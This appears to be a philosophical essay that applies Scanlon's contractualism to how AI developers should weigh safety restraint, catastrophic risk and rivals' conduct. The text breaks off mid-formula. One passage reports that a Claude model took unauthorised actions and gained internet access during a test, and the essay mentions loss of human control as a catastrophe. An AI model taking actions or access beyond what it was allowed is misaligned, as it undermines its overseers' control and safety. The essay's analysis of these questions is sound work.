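This gets worse when every developer adopts the rule, because none knows exactly what safeguards the others use. Suppose Alder suspects, wrongly, that Birch has quietly shortened its tests, and shortens its own. Birch notices and does the same. Each can now correctly name a rival that has dropped its safeguards, so neither has to restore its own first. A requirement to confirm the facts, like the one in OpenAI's clause, would prevent this. But a single real defection, such as Cedar's, would still release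 the whole industry from restraint.

The man who is ill might welcome the speed, because a cure that came a year sooner could save his life. His objection to a slower rule can therefore be as strong as the nurse's objection to a faster one. But the matching rule serves him badly, because it lets Alder drop its safeguards whether or not that brings a cure closer, and Cedar's misconduct has no bearing on how much he would gain. He would do better with a rule that let developers release medical tools early when the benefits justified it.

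Alder's owners have the most obvious reason to like the matching rule, since it lets the company keep its place. But they would gain less than it seems, as a dispute between Scanlon and Derek Parfit about organs helps to show. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but lengthen White's by many more. He thought that Scanlon's theory would require the gift. Scanlon replies that if White could demand an organ whenever he would benefit more than its owner, the next patient could demand it from White, who could then never count on keeping it. Similarly, Alder may drop its safeguards to win back customers, but Birch may drop its own the following week, leaving Alder's owners with a brief lead in a more dangerous world.

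Birch also has a complaint, because under this rule it can lose Alder's restraint through Cedar's conduct. Cedar might complain that it no longer benefits from being the only company to skip the tests, but it had that advantage only because the others were paying for them.

The best defence of the matching rule comes from Scanlon's own remarks about conventions. He thinks some acts are wrong mainly because they break an established practice that people need. One person's breach of a norm about ozone or climate usually has trivial effects, and it is wrong because others are keeping a fair and necessary norm, so where nobody keeps such a norm, there is none to break. A developer could argue that safety testing is a practice of this kind, and that it binds companies while they all observe it but not once they have given it up.

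Scanlon separates these cases from killing, injuring and misleading people. Our reasons for objecting to those, he writes, "do not depend on the acceptance of principles ruling them out." A frontier developer's contribution to the risk isn't trivial, so most of its restraint belongs with the duties not to kill or injure. Some of it may still depend on convention. If Birch and Cedar abandon the agreed six-month timetable, for example, Alder could reasonably switch to a different schedule or set of tests that was as good at catching a dangerous model.

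Even where a restraint is purely conventional, a developer isn't free to ignore it when others do. Scanlon holds that when people need a norm and none exists, each of them must make some effort to establish one, for instance by announcing that they think it necessary and would comply. Complying in secret, he adds, isn't enough. Cedar's defection therefore gives Alder the added task of helping to establish a common rule. A company that ran excellent tests but kept quiet about the need for common rules would still fall short.

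People at risk could reasonably reject the matching rule. The nurse could lose more under it than anyone could under the other two rules, except perhaps the man who is ill, and he has better ways of getting what he needs. Alder's one fair point is that a rival's conduct can change what Alder's own restraint achieves, but it can make that point under the exception rule, where it would have to prove it.

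### The ceiling or the exception

The other two rules are the serious candidates. Under the ceiling rule, the nurse can count on some restraint from Alder whatever Cedar does, which is the kind of security Mill had in mind. The ceiling can't be zero, because that would forbid nearly all development, and the man who is ill could reasonably reject it. The nurse might ask for the ceiling to come down as the industry grows, because the risks from several developers add up.

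The ceiling rule can also leave her worse off. Suppose Alder could make Birch's and Cedar's systems much safer by continuing above the ceiling, and that this would remove more danger than it added. The rule would still require Alder to stop, and she would face a greater chance of dying than she needed to. Knowing that Cedar would be to blame may not comfort her much.

Under the exception rule, the nurse can object that Alder's own model may kill her after Alder relied on a forecast about its competitors to cross a limit meant to protect her. So the strongest objection to each rule comes from the same person. Scanlon usually compares one person's burden with another's, but when we consider living under a rule for a long time, each of us is often on both sides of the comparison. The nurse needs to know which rule would leave her safer and better able to rely on being safe.

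Someone might think it matters a great deal which company's model kills the nurse, but the theory has some difficulty explaining why. Suikkanen discusses a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, but comparing individual burdens doesn't explain why, because the healthy person and each patient stand to lose the same thing. Scanlon has suggested elsewhere that people can reasonably refuse to treat their own bodies as on call for others. The nurse's case is different, though, because the healthy person would have been safe without the surgeon, while she is already in danger and the exception rule applies only if Alder's continuing reduces that danger.

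She has more in common with the residents in another of Scanlon's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. City officials have to remove hazardous waste near people's homes. The work will release enough of it to damage the lungs of anyone nearby, but leaving it would be far more dangerous, and they can't evacuate the city. If the officials take every reasonable precaution and warn people to stay indoors, they may go ahead, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it.

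Alder's situation differs from the officials' in ways that count against Alder. The residents can stay indoors, but most people warned of a pandemic or a loss of control would have nowhere to go. They could still dispute the company's claim and demand a law. The officials didn't produce the waste to sell it, while Alder makes a dangerous product and earns money from it. The nurse can fairly expect better evidence from Alder than the residents expect from the city.

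An invented example shows how much depends on that evidence. Suppose the nurse's risk falls by one percentage point when a developer is right to think that continuing makes people safer, and rises by two when it is wrong. If *q* is the share of cases in which developers that use the exception are right, she gains on average only if *q* × 1 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 2, so they must be right more than two thirds of the time. In general, if a correct decision removes *g* points of risk and a mistaken one adds *l*, the share must be above *l*/(*g* + *l*). If developers were right half the time, her risk would rise by half a point on average, even if all of them sincerely believed that they were protecting her.

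Developers with billions of dollars at stake are unlikely to judge the question neutrally. *Partial Compliance Theory*, by Kugelberg and Stemplowska, describes more than one way that moral rules can allow for human failings. A rule may tell conscientious people what to do when others misbehave, as the ethics of war does for a country under attack. Or it may allow for the inclination of the people it governs to fall short themselves. Their example is the early Covid regulations, when people debated how much could be expected of those inclined to carry on as before. The exception rule has to do both, because it tells Alder how to respond to Cedar and must work even if Alder is inclined to judge in its own favor.

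That is why the rule requires evidence that outsiders can check, which should raise the share of cases in which a developer is right. Publication matters because, according to Scanlon, security requires a justified belief that others accept limits on what they may do to us. The nurse can hardly have that belief if the limits depend on a memo she can't read. Without these conditions, the exception would let a developer cross the ceiling whenever it believed it was helping, and the nurse could reasonably reject that and insist on the ceiling.

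If the evidence is good, the ceiling rule is hard to defend on her behalf, because she would be accepting a greater chance of death only to make sure that it didn't come from one particular company. The exception is therefore the better rule in principle, and the ceiling applies until a developer has met the conditions for departing from it. Scanlon allows that some questions of this kind have no definite answer, and these may include cases where the evidence is decent but far from conclusive.

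The ceiling needs evidence too, since a company in Karnofsky's grey zone can't show that its own risk is low. But that doesn't support the exception, which requires Alder to estimate its own risk and also to predict how Birch and Cedar would behave with and without it. Anyone who doubts that developers can measure their own risk should be even more doubtful that they can make these predictions.

The exception must also address two problems with the case for continuing. Continuing can lower the total risk while increasing the danger to some people, and three developers can each cite the others as a reason to go ahead. The rule should therefore require that continuing make each exposed group safer. Scanlon's duty to help establish a missing norm also supports requiring any developer that uses the exception to publicly offer to stop if its rivals do.

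The other parties have weaker complaints. The man who is ill would probably prefer the exception, because it leaves more room for development. He could object to either rule, though, if the ceiling were so low that it blocked useful medicine for almost no gain in safety. Alder's owners would also prefer the exception, but would dislike disclosing so much to outsiders. Birch and Cedar might complain that Alder was claiming to be the responsible one to stay ahead of them. They would have a point if Alder judged its own claim, but outsiders check it.

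### Rules for a world in which others don't comply

The test involves imagining that people generally adopt a rule, and developers haven't generally adopted any of these. Murphy, in *Nonlegislative Justification*, thinks that imagining general adoption is a fundamental mistake in Scanlon's official theory. Legislators can consider the effects of general compliance because the law will bring most of it about, but moral philosophers have no such power. Murphy thinks it would be mad to work out an ideal zoning code for New York, stricter than the legal one, and then tell your neighbours that their perfectly legal extension is morally forbidden. Similarly, he thinks "What if everyone did that?" is a good question to ask a child who is about to throw paper onto a clean street, but not onto a filthy one, where everybody is already doing it.

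To show how much some of these theories require us to imagine, Murphy quotes Parfit on a related thought experiment, drawn from Kant, in which one person chooses the principles that billions of people will accept, now and in all future centuries. For theories that judge rules by their consequences, Parfit suggested choosing rules that would make things go best however many people followed them. Murphy doubts that this can work, because rules designed for 90 percent compliance may be pointless or harmful at 60 percent, and we can't tell what a world with 60 percent compliance would be like without knowing what the other 40 percent would be doing.

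This could help a defender of the matching rule, who might say that the ceiling looks attractive if every developer keeps to it, but Cedar won't, so Alder would be following a rule designed for conditions that don't exist.

But all three rules already address what to do when a rival doesn't comply. The ceiling applies "whatever its rivals do," and the exception depends on how particular rivals would respond. Murphy's worry about unknown noncompliers is also less serious for an industry with a few leading companies than for humanity as a whole, because outsiders can study what each company does.

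Murphy's alternative leads to much the same result. He would keep Scanlon's idea of justifying ourselves to the people we affect, but only for "cases like this in circumstances like these". So Alder has to justify itself to the nurse now, after Cedar's release. It can tell her that it would lose money and customers, and perhaps that it could make her safer by continuing, but it can't offer her Cedar's release as a reason in itself. She can reply that she might die, so the matching rule fails here without any appeal to an imaginary world.

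The comparison between the other rules does shift somewhat towards the exception. Part of the ceiling's value was that people could rely on the whole industry, and on Murphy's view we could not count that if the rest of the industry ignored the ceiling. The objection that Alder is likely to be wrong about its own good effects is unaffected, since it concerns Alder's judgement in the real world.

In *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, Southwood calls the general problem the "conditional fallacy". A theory commits it by applying a rule that suits ideal people in ideal conditions to actual people, for whom it is a bad rule. His example is Alma, a squash player who is such a bad loser that she can't shake a winner's hand without punching her in the face. A perfectly rational Alma would shake hands, but the actual Alma ought to go away and cool down. Southwood explores the suggestion that we ask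 what ideal contractors would advise people like us to do, instead of which rules they would follow themselves.

Ideal developers might need no inspectors, because each could promise to stop when continuing no longer helped, and the others could believe it. But an actual company that knows money will bias its judgement should act as Alma does and stay out of the situation, by letting an independent body decide whether it may go above the ceiling. On this approach, outside control is part of what a biased company owes the public, even if its directors are honest.

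### Whether the test adds anything

An old objection to Scanlon's theory is that it explains wrongness too indirectly. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought he had the explanation backwards, and that people would agree to forbid certain acts because the acts are plainly wrong. Simon Blackburn asked why, if a principle is objectionable because it leads to vast inequality, we should cite a hypothetical agreement instead of the inequality itself. A critic could likewise say that releasing Alder's untested model is wrong because it might kill the nurse, whether or not anyone could reasonably reject a rule permitting the release.

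That is largely right for the matching rule. The argument from her claim not to be put in danger leads to the same conclusion without relying on Scanlon. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because judgements about which objections are reasonable draw on the same convictions as our other moral judgements.

The test is more useful when there is danger on both sides. People may die if Alder continues and may die if it stops, so "it could kill her" doesn't settle the choice between the ceiling and the exception. We could choose the option with fewer expected deaths, but that could justify putting some people in more danger because others would gain. With Scanlon's comparison, we consider each person's objection separately, including the security, as well as the lives, that people could lose under an exception.

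Another version of the complaint is that the theory assumes its conclusions. Brad Hooker warned that if only people who already draw certain moral distinctions count as reasonable, the distinctions come from the philosopher and not from the test. With AI, assuming that a reasonable person puts caution before progress would immediately decide the question for the ceiling rule, and assuming the reverse would always decide it for the man who is ill. The objections above should therefore rest on what each person stands to lose or gain.

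*Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) describes a subtler problem with contractualist principles, which seem to reach too far because the generic reasons they rest on are present in only some of the cases they cover. People have good reason to want the ceiling rule because systems above the ceiling generally make them less safe, but the rule would also forbid the unusual system that made everyone safer. The exception reduces this overreach but makes the rule more complicated and easier to abuse.

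Critics may still wonder what the wrongness of an act adds to the harm it does. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, explains Scanlon's concern with a comparison to flossing. If someone asks why it matters that not flossing is imprudent, we can mention gum disease and, more generally, the person's own well-being. The answer is much less obvious when someone asks why it matters that an act is wrong. Scanlon's answer concerns our relations with other people, whom we recognise as equals by acting in ways we could justify to them. The nurse would lose her life whether she died in a natural pandemic or because Alder had stopped testing when Cedar did, but in the second case Alder would also have treated her as someone whose objections didn't count.

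### What the owners stand to lose

Stopping could cost a leading developer's shareholders many billions of dollars in total, but on Scanlon's view they can't pool their losses to outweigh one nurse's objection, just as the football viewers can't pool their lost minutes against Jones. Most of the shareholders would each lose part of their savings. The worst-off person on Alder's side is probably an employee, perhaps an engineer who loses her job and with it the right to live in the country. Her complaint is serious, but less so than the nurse's, because the nurse could die.

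Parfit thinks the strength of an objection depends partly on how badly off the objector is, and partly on whether anyone is responsible for the burden. Both considerations weaken the owners' case. They are mostly better off than the people at risk, and they chose to invest in a company whose own leaders describe its work as dangerous. Scanlon similarly notes that people who don't want the burden of keeping a promise can avoid it by not making one. The nurse had no comparable way to avoid the risk.

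Parfit rejects Scanlon's ban on adding up different people's claims. In his example, Jack and a million others will all die at 30, and doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or give everybody, including Jack, five more years. Scanlon's rule favours Jack, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong. If numbers count, the millions of people whose pensions hold Alder's shares could perhaps outweigh the nurse, but a catastrophe would have far more victims than any company has shareholders. Parfit's example also compares years of life with years of life, among people who are equally badly off. He would give extra weight to the claims of whoever is worse off, so his changes would leave the owners in a weaker position.

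Scanlon also thinks that when people call a moral rule too demanding, they consider only those who would have to give something up. They forget to ask whether everyone else could accept what would happen to them if nobody did. A rule that never required Alder's owners to lose money might demand little of them but require the nurse to risk her life.

Burdens that repeatedly fall on the same person add up, which gives a careful developer a better complaint. Scanlon imagines someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised, and whose burden may grow because other passers-by do nothing. Even if she must keep rescuing the children, her burden is a good reason to reject a principle that excuses everyone from building a fence or hiring a lifeguard. Alder can likewise argue that it shouldn't have to keep paying for caution while its competitors save the money, and that they and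 the government must help set up rules that bind every developer. It can make this complaint while keeping its own safeguards in place.

The owners or staff could sometimes have the stronger objection. If the ceiling were so low that Alder had to close to remove a one-in-ten-billion chance of disaster, the engineer would lose her livelihood over a risk that nobody would notice, and she could reasonably ask for a higher ceiling. Losses like hers should therefore affect how strict the limit is, but they don't support the matching rule, which would let Alder drop its safeguards however large the danger was. When the chance of disaster is neither negligible nor substantial, her certain loss is much harder to compare with the nurse's chance of losing everything.

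## How contractualism weighs a small chance of catastrophe for everyone

An engineer's lost job is hard to compare with a nurse's chance of dying, partly because a chance of harm isn't yet a harm to anybody. Scanlon's test compares what different people stand to suffer. Contractualists disagree about how strong the nurse's objection is if a release gives her a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. It might be as strong as an objection to death, since she may die, or very weak, since the release gives her only a tiny chance of dying. The answer often determines whether a developer may go ahead.

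Contractualists can't set the problem of risk aside as unusual. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who observes that no conduct is certain beforehand to harm others. Even if someone points a gun at your head and pulls the trigger, it may misfire. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma. If people may object to what actually happens to them, almost any large public project becomes hard to justify, because somebody will probably die in it. If they may object only to what they could expect beforehand, it is no longer clear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis, in which enough small gains can outweigh a death.

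### Judging a risk beforehand

James recommends the ex ante view, which bases people's objections on their prospects. A person's objection to a risk is as strong as her objection to the harm itself, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. The best-known defence of this view is Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The risky one gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand will die.

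Frick prefers the risky vaccine because it gives each child better prospects. Rüger, who goes on to criticise the argument, gives a healthy life a value of 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For any one child, say Ann, the safe vaccine is then worth 8 and the risky one 9.99 on average, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the risky one. The same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, the government can tell every family that it did what was best for their child, given what it knew. Scanlon took the opposite side in 1998, but Rüger notes that Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

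A problem arises when a particular person is already bound to be harmed but nobody knows who it is. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) retells an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them will certainly hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury the mine would cause. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of the injury, so beforehand each has an objection only a tenth as strong as yours, and it seems that you may leave the mine there.

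Most people will think this is wrong, because one labourer will lose far more than you would, and it hardly matters that you don't know which one. James would treat the case as an easy rescue, since each labourer faces a substantial danger and you would only be ill for a while. That is plausible when each labourer's risk is 1 percent, but less so with a hundred thousand labourers and one mine, where nobody's danger is substantial and one of them will still step on it.

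In an example from Rüger, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, which will stop the bullets but leave the hostages slightly disfigured for life. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If a disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has a higher expected value of life if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52). On the ex ante view, you should then let Zeta die, even though the only change is that you can't see her.

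Scanlon originally worried about rules that look good to everyone in advance but later treat some people terribly. For example, a lottery that picked a few people for painful medical experiments, whether or not they agreed, might improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, including when the experiments are carried out. For an AI developer, this would mean that good prospects at the start of training don't justify a release two years later. If the tests go badly, the developer has to justify the release again to people whose prospects are now worse.

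### Judging a risk by its outcome

On the ex post view, people object to what actually happens to them. The injured labourer's objection has its full strength even though nobody knew beforehand who would be injured and a hundred people shared the risk.

The standard difficulty with the ex post view is that it forbids too much. In Frick's virus case, it favours the safe vaccine, which leaves a million children with a paralysed leg, because each death is worse than any one paralysed leg. It also seems to rule out air travel, since falling debris will sooner or later kill somebody on the ground, and no passenger would lose anything so serious by staying at home. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the view by limiting it to foreseeable harms, where it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer. If harm to someone is less certain than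 that, he thinks, even an ex post contractualist may discount it by its improbability.

But the chance that somebody suffers depends on how many people a decision covers. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) imagines that California could treat its water with a chemical that carries a 1 in 40 million chance of death for each resident. Across the whole state, with forty million people, a death is quite likely. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000, the chance is only slightly over 1 percent. Under the ex post view, it could then be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for each county to use it, although every resident would face the same danger either way. A developer could exploit this by releasing a risky system region by region and pointing out each time that a death was unlikely.

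### One million people at the same odds

Suppose Alder wants to release a system that would spare each of a million people two weeks of illness, but would also give each of them a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. For comparison, Steuwer cites an American's lifetime odds of being struck by lightning as a little over 1 in 180,000.

The danger could take two forms. If the risks are separate, the system occasionally makes a fatal mistake with one patient, and its mistakes are unrelated. On average ten people die. The number could easily be seven or thirteen, but the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. If the risk is shared, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the system kills all one million people, and otherwise it kills none, so the average is again ten deaths.

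The difference appears when we rank people by how they fare, from worst to best, and work out the chance that the person at each rank dies.

| Place in the line | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst off | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| Tenth worst off | 54% | 0.001% |
| Twentieth worst off | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| Best off | practically 0% | 0.001% |

If the table had a row for each of the one million places, each column would add up to ten expected deaths. With separate risks, almost all of those deaths fall on the first twenty or so places, whereas a shared risk gives everyone in the line the same small chance of dying.

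On the ex ante view, the two cases are alike. Each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and is certain to avoid two weeks of illness, so if the risk is worth taking for one person, it is worth taking for everyone. On the ex post view, the separate risks are unacceptable because somebody will almost certainly die to spare others two weeks of illness, but the shared risk is acceptable because even the worst-off person has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The ex post view is therefore stricter about ten probable deaths than about a small chance of killing everyone.

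Steuwer uses a similar example, a gas that might kill every Californian, to argue that supporters of the ex post view can't achieve two of their aims together without adding up a million tiny complaints. They want to treat cases alike when the expected number of deaths is the same, and they want to discount complaints about unlikely harms. If they add up complaints to achieve both when a risk is shared, they would have trouble explaining why the complaints of millions of football viewers can't outweigh Jones's complaint about his electric shocks.

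Scanlon now thinks it was a mistake to rule out adding up different people's claims. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, he argues that equally strong reasons on opposite sides can counterbalance each other. If a rescuer must choose between saving four strangers and saving three, one of the four has a reason that nothing on the other side matches. Weaker reasons can also count against stronger ones, but only if they are relevant to the decision, and he has no general account of when they are. Counting reasons this way helps most when the people at risk and the people who benefit are different. When everybody bears the same risk for the same benefit, there are no opposing groups to count.

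An AI catastrophe mostly resembles the shared case. Human extinction would kill everyone or nobody, and a lasting loss of human control would affect everyone. A pathogen made with a model's help would be somewhere in between. If it killed one person in ten, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death for each person would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outbreak. The worst-off tenth's ex post complaint would rest on that larger chance, making it ten times as strong as in the shared case but still weak. Fatal errors by medical software or self-driving cars mostly happen independently of one another, so the ex ante and ex post views conflict there.

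For the worst catastrophes, the choice between ex ante and ex post contractualism matters less than the length of the dispute suggests. Rüger's objection about hidden victims doesn't apply, because everyone would share the same fate. Both ex ante contractualists and ex post contractualists who discount improbable harms would conclude that the nurse has no strong objection to a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction that comes with a decent benefit for her.

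The nurse does have a much stronger objection to a rule that lets developers run such a risk repeatedly. If each release carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and the industry makes four such releases a year for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 33 percent. She bears the risk of all forty releases, and few of them would give her a benefit worth a one-in-three risk to her life.

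### Combining the two views

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view and answer the objections to it by letting people complain about risk as well as harm. Someone who survives another person's game of Russian roulette has a complaint about the danger, as do the people a drunk driver could have hit. If the gun fires, the victim has two complaints, one about being shot and one about the danger.

In Frick's vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg could object to the paralysis and also to a policy that made it certain. A child who died could object to the death and to a policy that exposed them to only a 0.1 percent risk of it. If risk counts heavily enough, the paralysed child has the stronger combined objection, and the government may choose the risky vaccine. For Alder's shared risk, Suikkanen's proposal has an advantage over the plain ex post view because people can still object that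 Alder risked their lives even if, as is likely, nothing goes wrong.

The weakness is that Suikkanen doesn't specify how much a risk counts. He points out that any plausible opinion about when a larger group should come first will match some version of his theory. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but we then have to know whether Alder's gamble was acceptable before we can choose a version.

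Steuwer keeps the ex ante view but changes which chances count. He distinguishes a luckless victim, who could have escaped, from a doomed one, whose fate was already settled, though nobody knew it. The labourer in the minefield may be luckless, if chance determines where he steps. Suppose a medical model reliably misreads the scans of people with one rare gene. Those patients are doomed, and Steuwer would let them object as if their deaths were certain, whether or not anyone could name them. If the model made as many mistakes at random, its victims would only be luckless.

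His distinction is useful for AI products, but it helps little with extinction. A model's training may already have settled whether it will turn against people, but then either everyone is doomed or nobody is. Not knowing which is different from knowing that someone will be harmed but not who.

Steuwer also thinks an individual's complaint could give way when the expected number of victims is high enough, just as many philosophers think rights must occasionally give way to prevent a moral catastrophe. He doesn't say how many expected victims that would take. At the odds in the example, a risk shared by eight billion people would mean 80,000 expected deaths, but that figure doesn't capture the difference between losing 80,000 people and losing everyone.

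### When the same system also saves lives

Developers expect AI to bring larger benefits than sparing people two weeks of illness. Suppose that Alder's system adds the same 1 in 100,000 chance of shared catastrophe, but that its medical discoveries lower each person's chance of dying from disease by 3 in 100,000. Each person is then safer on balance, so the release is permissible on the ex ante view. It is probably permissible on the ex post view too, because without the system about thirty people will die of diseases that it could have cured. Endörfer discusses a similar point that James makes about ambulances. Letting them ignore traffic rules makes the roads more dangerous for everybody, but each of us stands a good chance of needing one.

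That argument requires each person to gain, and real people gain very different amounts. Suppose that AI as a whole carries a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, close to what Evan Hubinger guessed for the next decade. A thirty-year-old with fifty years left would break even only if AI medicine added more than five and a half years to her life. An eighty-year-old with five years left would need less than seven months, so he might reasonably want the gamble while she reasonably refused it. People whose clinics couldn't afford the new treatments would run the same risk and might get nothing for it. *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, a more general critique, argues that the ex ante version introduces problems which confine it to a few stylised cases. Frick's vaccine, which gives every child identical odds, looks like one of those cases.

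Unequal prospects can also make the ex ante view err in the opposite direction. In another of Frick's cases, Gareth, a miner, is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead lower the risk of a fatal accident for a hundred other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. Gareth faces nearly certain death, so his objection is stronger than anyone else's. It remains stronger if there are a million other miners, although rescuing him would then mean about twenty thousand more deaths. By the same reasoning, a man who would certainly die without Alder's model could demand its release even if it gave the rest of humanity nothing except a small risk of extinction. Frick accepts that the theory gives the wrong answer with so many miners, and says that considerations outside contractualism, such as the general loss of life, must then decide the matter. Rüger replies that a defender of the ex post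 view could appeal to the same considerations.

Another condition matters more in practice. Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. Most medical discoveries may not need the most capable general models. If a narrower system, or the same system after two more years of testing, could produce most of the cures, Alder would have to justify the extra danger by the extra cures alone. The comparison should also include the people who would die of curable diseases during those two years.

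### Refusing a good bet

Even if every person's odds improve and there is no safer route, refusing may be reasonable, because people can care about more than their odds.

Scanlon's recent discussion of organ donation suggests one reason. He compares choosing a rule for oneself with choosing it for everybody. One person might reasonably give up the right to keep her own organs in return for a claim on other people's, and another might reasonably decline. When both choices are reasonable, people have a reason to want to make the choice themselves, which a rule for everybody prevents. A developer that takes a risk of extinction that everyone shares likewise makes the choice for everybody, including those who would have declined.

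This reason isn't decisive, because refusing the bet also binds everybody. An eighty-year-old who would gladly take the bet can't, and he may well be dead before anybody reconsiders. But those who prefer caution lose more if the bet goes wrong, because nobody will be left to correct the mistake, whereas caution leaves the choice open for everybody who is still alive.

Compensation is the usual way to reconcile people to risks they didn't choose. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a piece of a passing aeroplane. Jeb is one of ten million people under the flight paths, each with a one in a million chance of such an injury. If $500,000 would make up for the injury, the airlines could promise that sum to each victim or pay everyone 50 cents in advance. Before anyone is injured, the two schemes are worth the same to each person, so anyone who looks only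 at prospects has no reason to insist on compensating victims afterwards. If the advance payment rose to a dollar, most people would have reason to prefer it. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already been paid.

He considers several replies on behalf of the ex ante view. People might fear being left with nothing after an injury, or might dislike gambling, but a somewhat larger payment in advance would make up for either. We might owe Jeb help because he is hurt, whatever the scheme provides. But if that help were as generous as full compensation, the ex post view would permit air travel too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage.

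Death is worse than Jeb's injury in this respect, since no payment can make a dead person as well off as before. If people's risks were separate, the developer could support the families of those who died, using money from surviving customers. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so any compensation would have to come in advance. If a court valued a death at $5 million, the payment for a 1 in 100,000 risk would be $50 per person. That is callous in the way Endörfer describes, and the developer would have no chance to do better afterwards. Endörfer's version of the ex post view allows discounting when a death is unlikely, so it wouldn't automatically forbid such a risk. But a risk with no possible remedy seems worse than an equally improbable one whose victims we could help, and a developer should need more than a slight improvement in everyone's odds to justify taking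 it.

People who never exist can't object, but if humanity permanently loses control of AI and survives, a woman born in 2060 will inherit a world she can't change, as a result of a bet made before her birth. She may also benefit from the cures, but her grandparents weighed their own chances of dying in the 2030s, a risk she never faced.

### What people say they want

A survey of who would take the bet can't settle whether an objection is reasonable under Scanlon's test, because the test counts only what he calls generic reasons, which come from a person's position and not from her opinions. The nurse has a strong reason to avoid extinction whether or not she has heard of the danger, and her objection doesn't become stronger if most of her neighbours share it.

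Surveys matter more on an approach that starts from the population's risk preferences, meaning how much danger people would accept for a given gain. A government might then limit AI risk to what its citizens say they would tolerate. This approach allows for reasonable disagreement between a thirty-year-old and an eighty-year-old, but somebody has to decide whose preference counts. If the limit follows the most timid citizen, one person can veto everything. If it follows the person in the middle, up to half the population has to bear more risk than they would accept, and the majority has waived other people's claims without the right to do so.

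Polls so far don't measure what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for AI's benefits. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll of American adults published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, is evidence against any developer's claim that the public tacitly consents to the present pace. But a person could give that answer because she fears for her job, distrusts the companies or worries about extinction, and she might still want better cancer drugs next year. Pollsters would have to ask her what chance of losing everything she would accept for those drugs, and people are notoriously bad at telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The poll also leaves out people in other countries, such as a nurse in Lagos.

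Even under Scanlon's test, surveys can correct a developer's picture of what people have reason to want. An executive who loves new technology may assume that everyone would trade some safety for speed, and a researcher focused on extinction may underrate how much a sick person wants a cure. Surveying sick and healthy people in both poor and rich countries would show which burdens the developer had left out. The developer would then have to weigh those burdens properly, regardless of how many people had mentioned them.

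## Evidence on whether continuing lowers the total risk

A developer can't learn from surveys whether continuing makes a catastrophe less likely, because that depends on how its rivals respond. The case for continuing holds only if the developer is safer than its rivals and its presence makes them safer or slower, since a careful company that changes nobody else's behaviour only adds its own risk to the total. Rivals must also not become more careful if the developer stops. If they would, the public might gain from its stopping.

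Even the claim to be safer is hard to check from outside. At the start of September, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had become the second leading developer, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary halt to some of its advanced training. The halt lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test, and in one case a misconfigured testing environment gave a model access to the internet. Anthropic may still be the safer company. It may test more than others or admit more, so a count of accidents can't show whether a company is careless or candid.

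### A race among three identical labs

Since a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, economists and game theorists have used mathematical models of AI races to study how rivals respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in what AI forecasters call the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research, which gets a fixed 5 percent.

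Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so labs that advance slowly know more when they reach each dangerous level of capability. They also spend longer exposed to the dangers of that level. Under Gan's assumptions, the extra knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure, so slowing down makes everyone safer.

If the three labs race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that is best for the three of them together, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. That rule leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. Under the best rule that lengthens the period by no more than a year, it lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

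Gan explains the gap by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. The answer uses cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts the extra month only if a month's delay across the industry would cut cumulative hazard by at least

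*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

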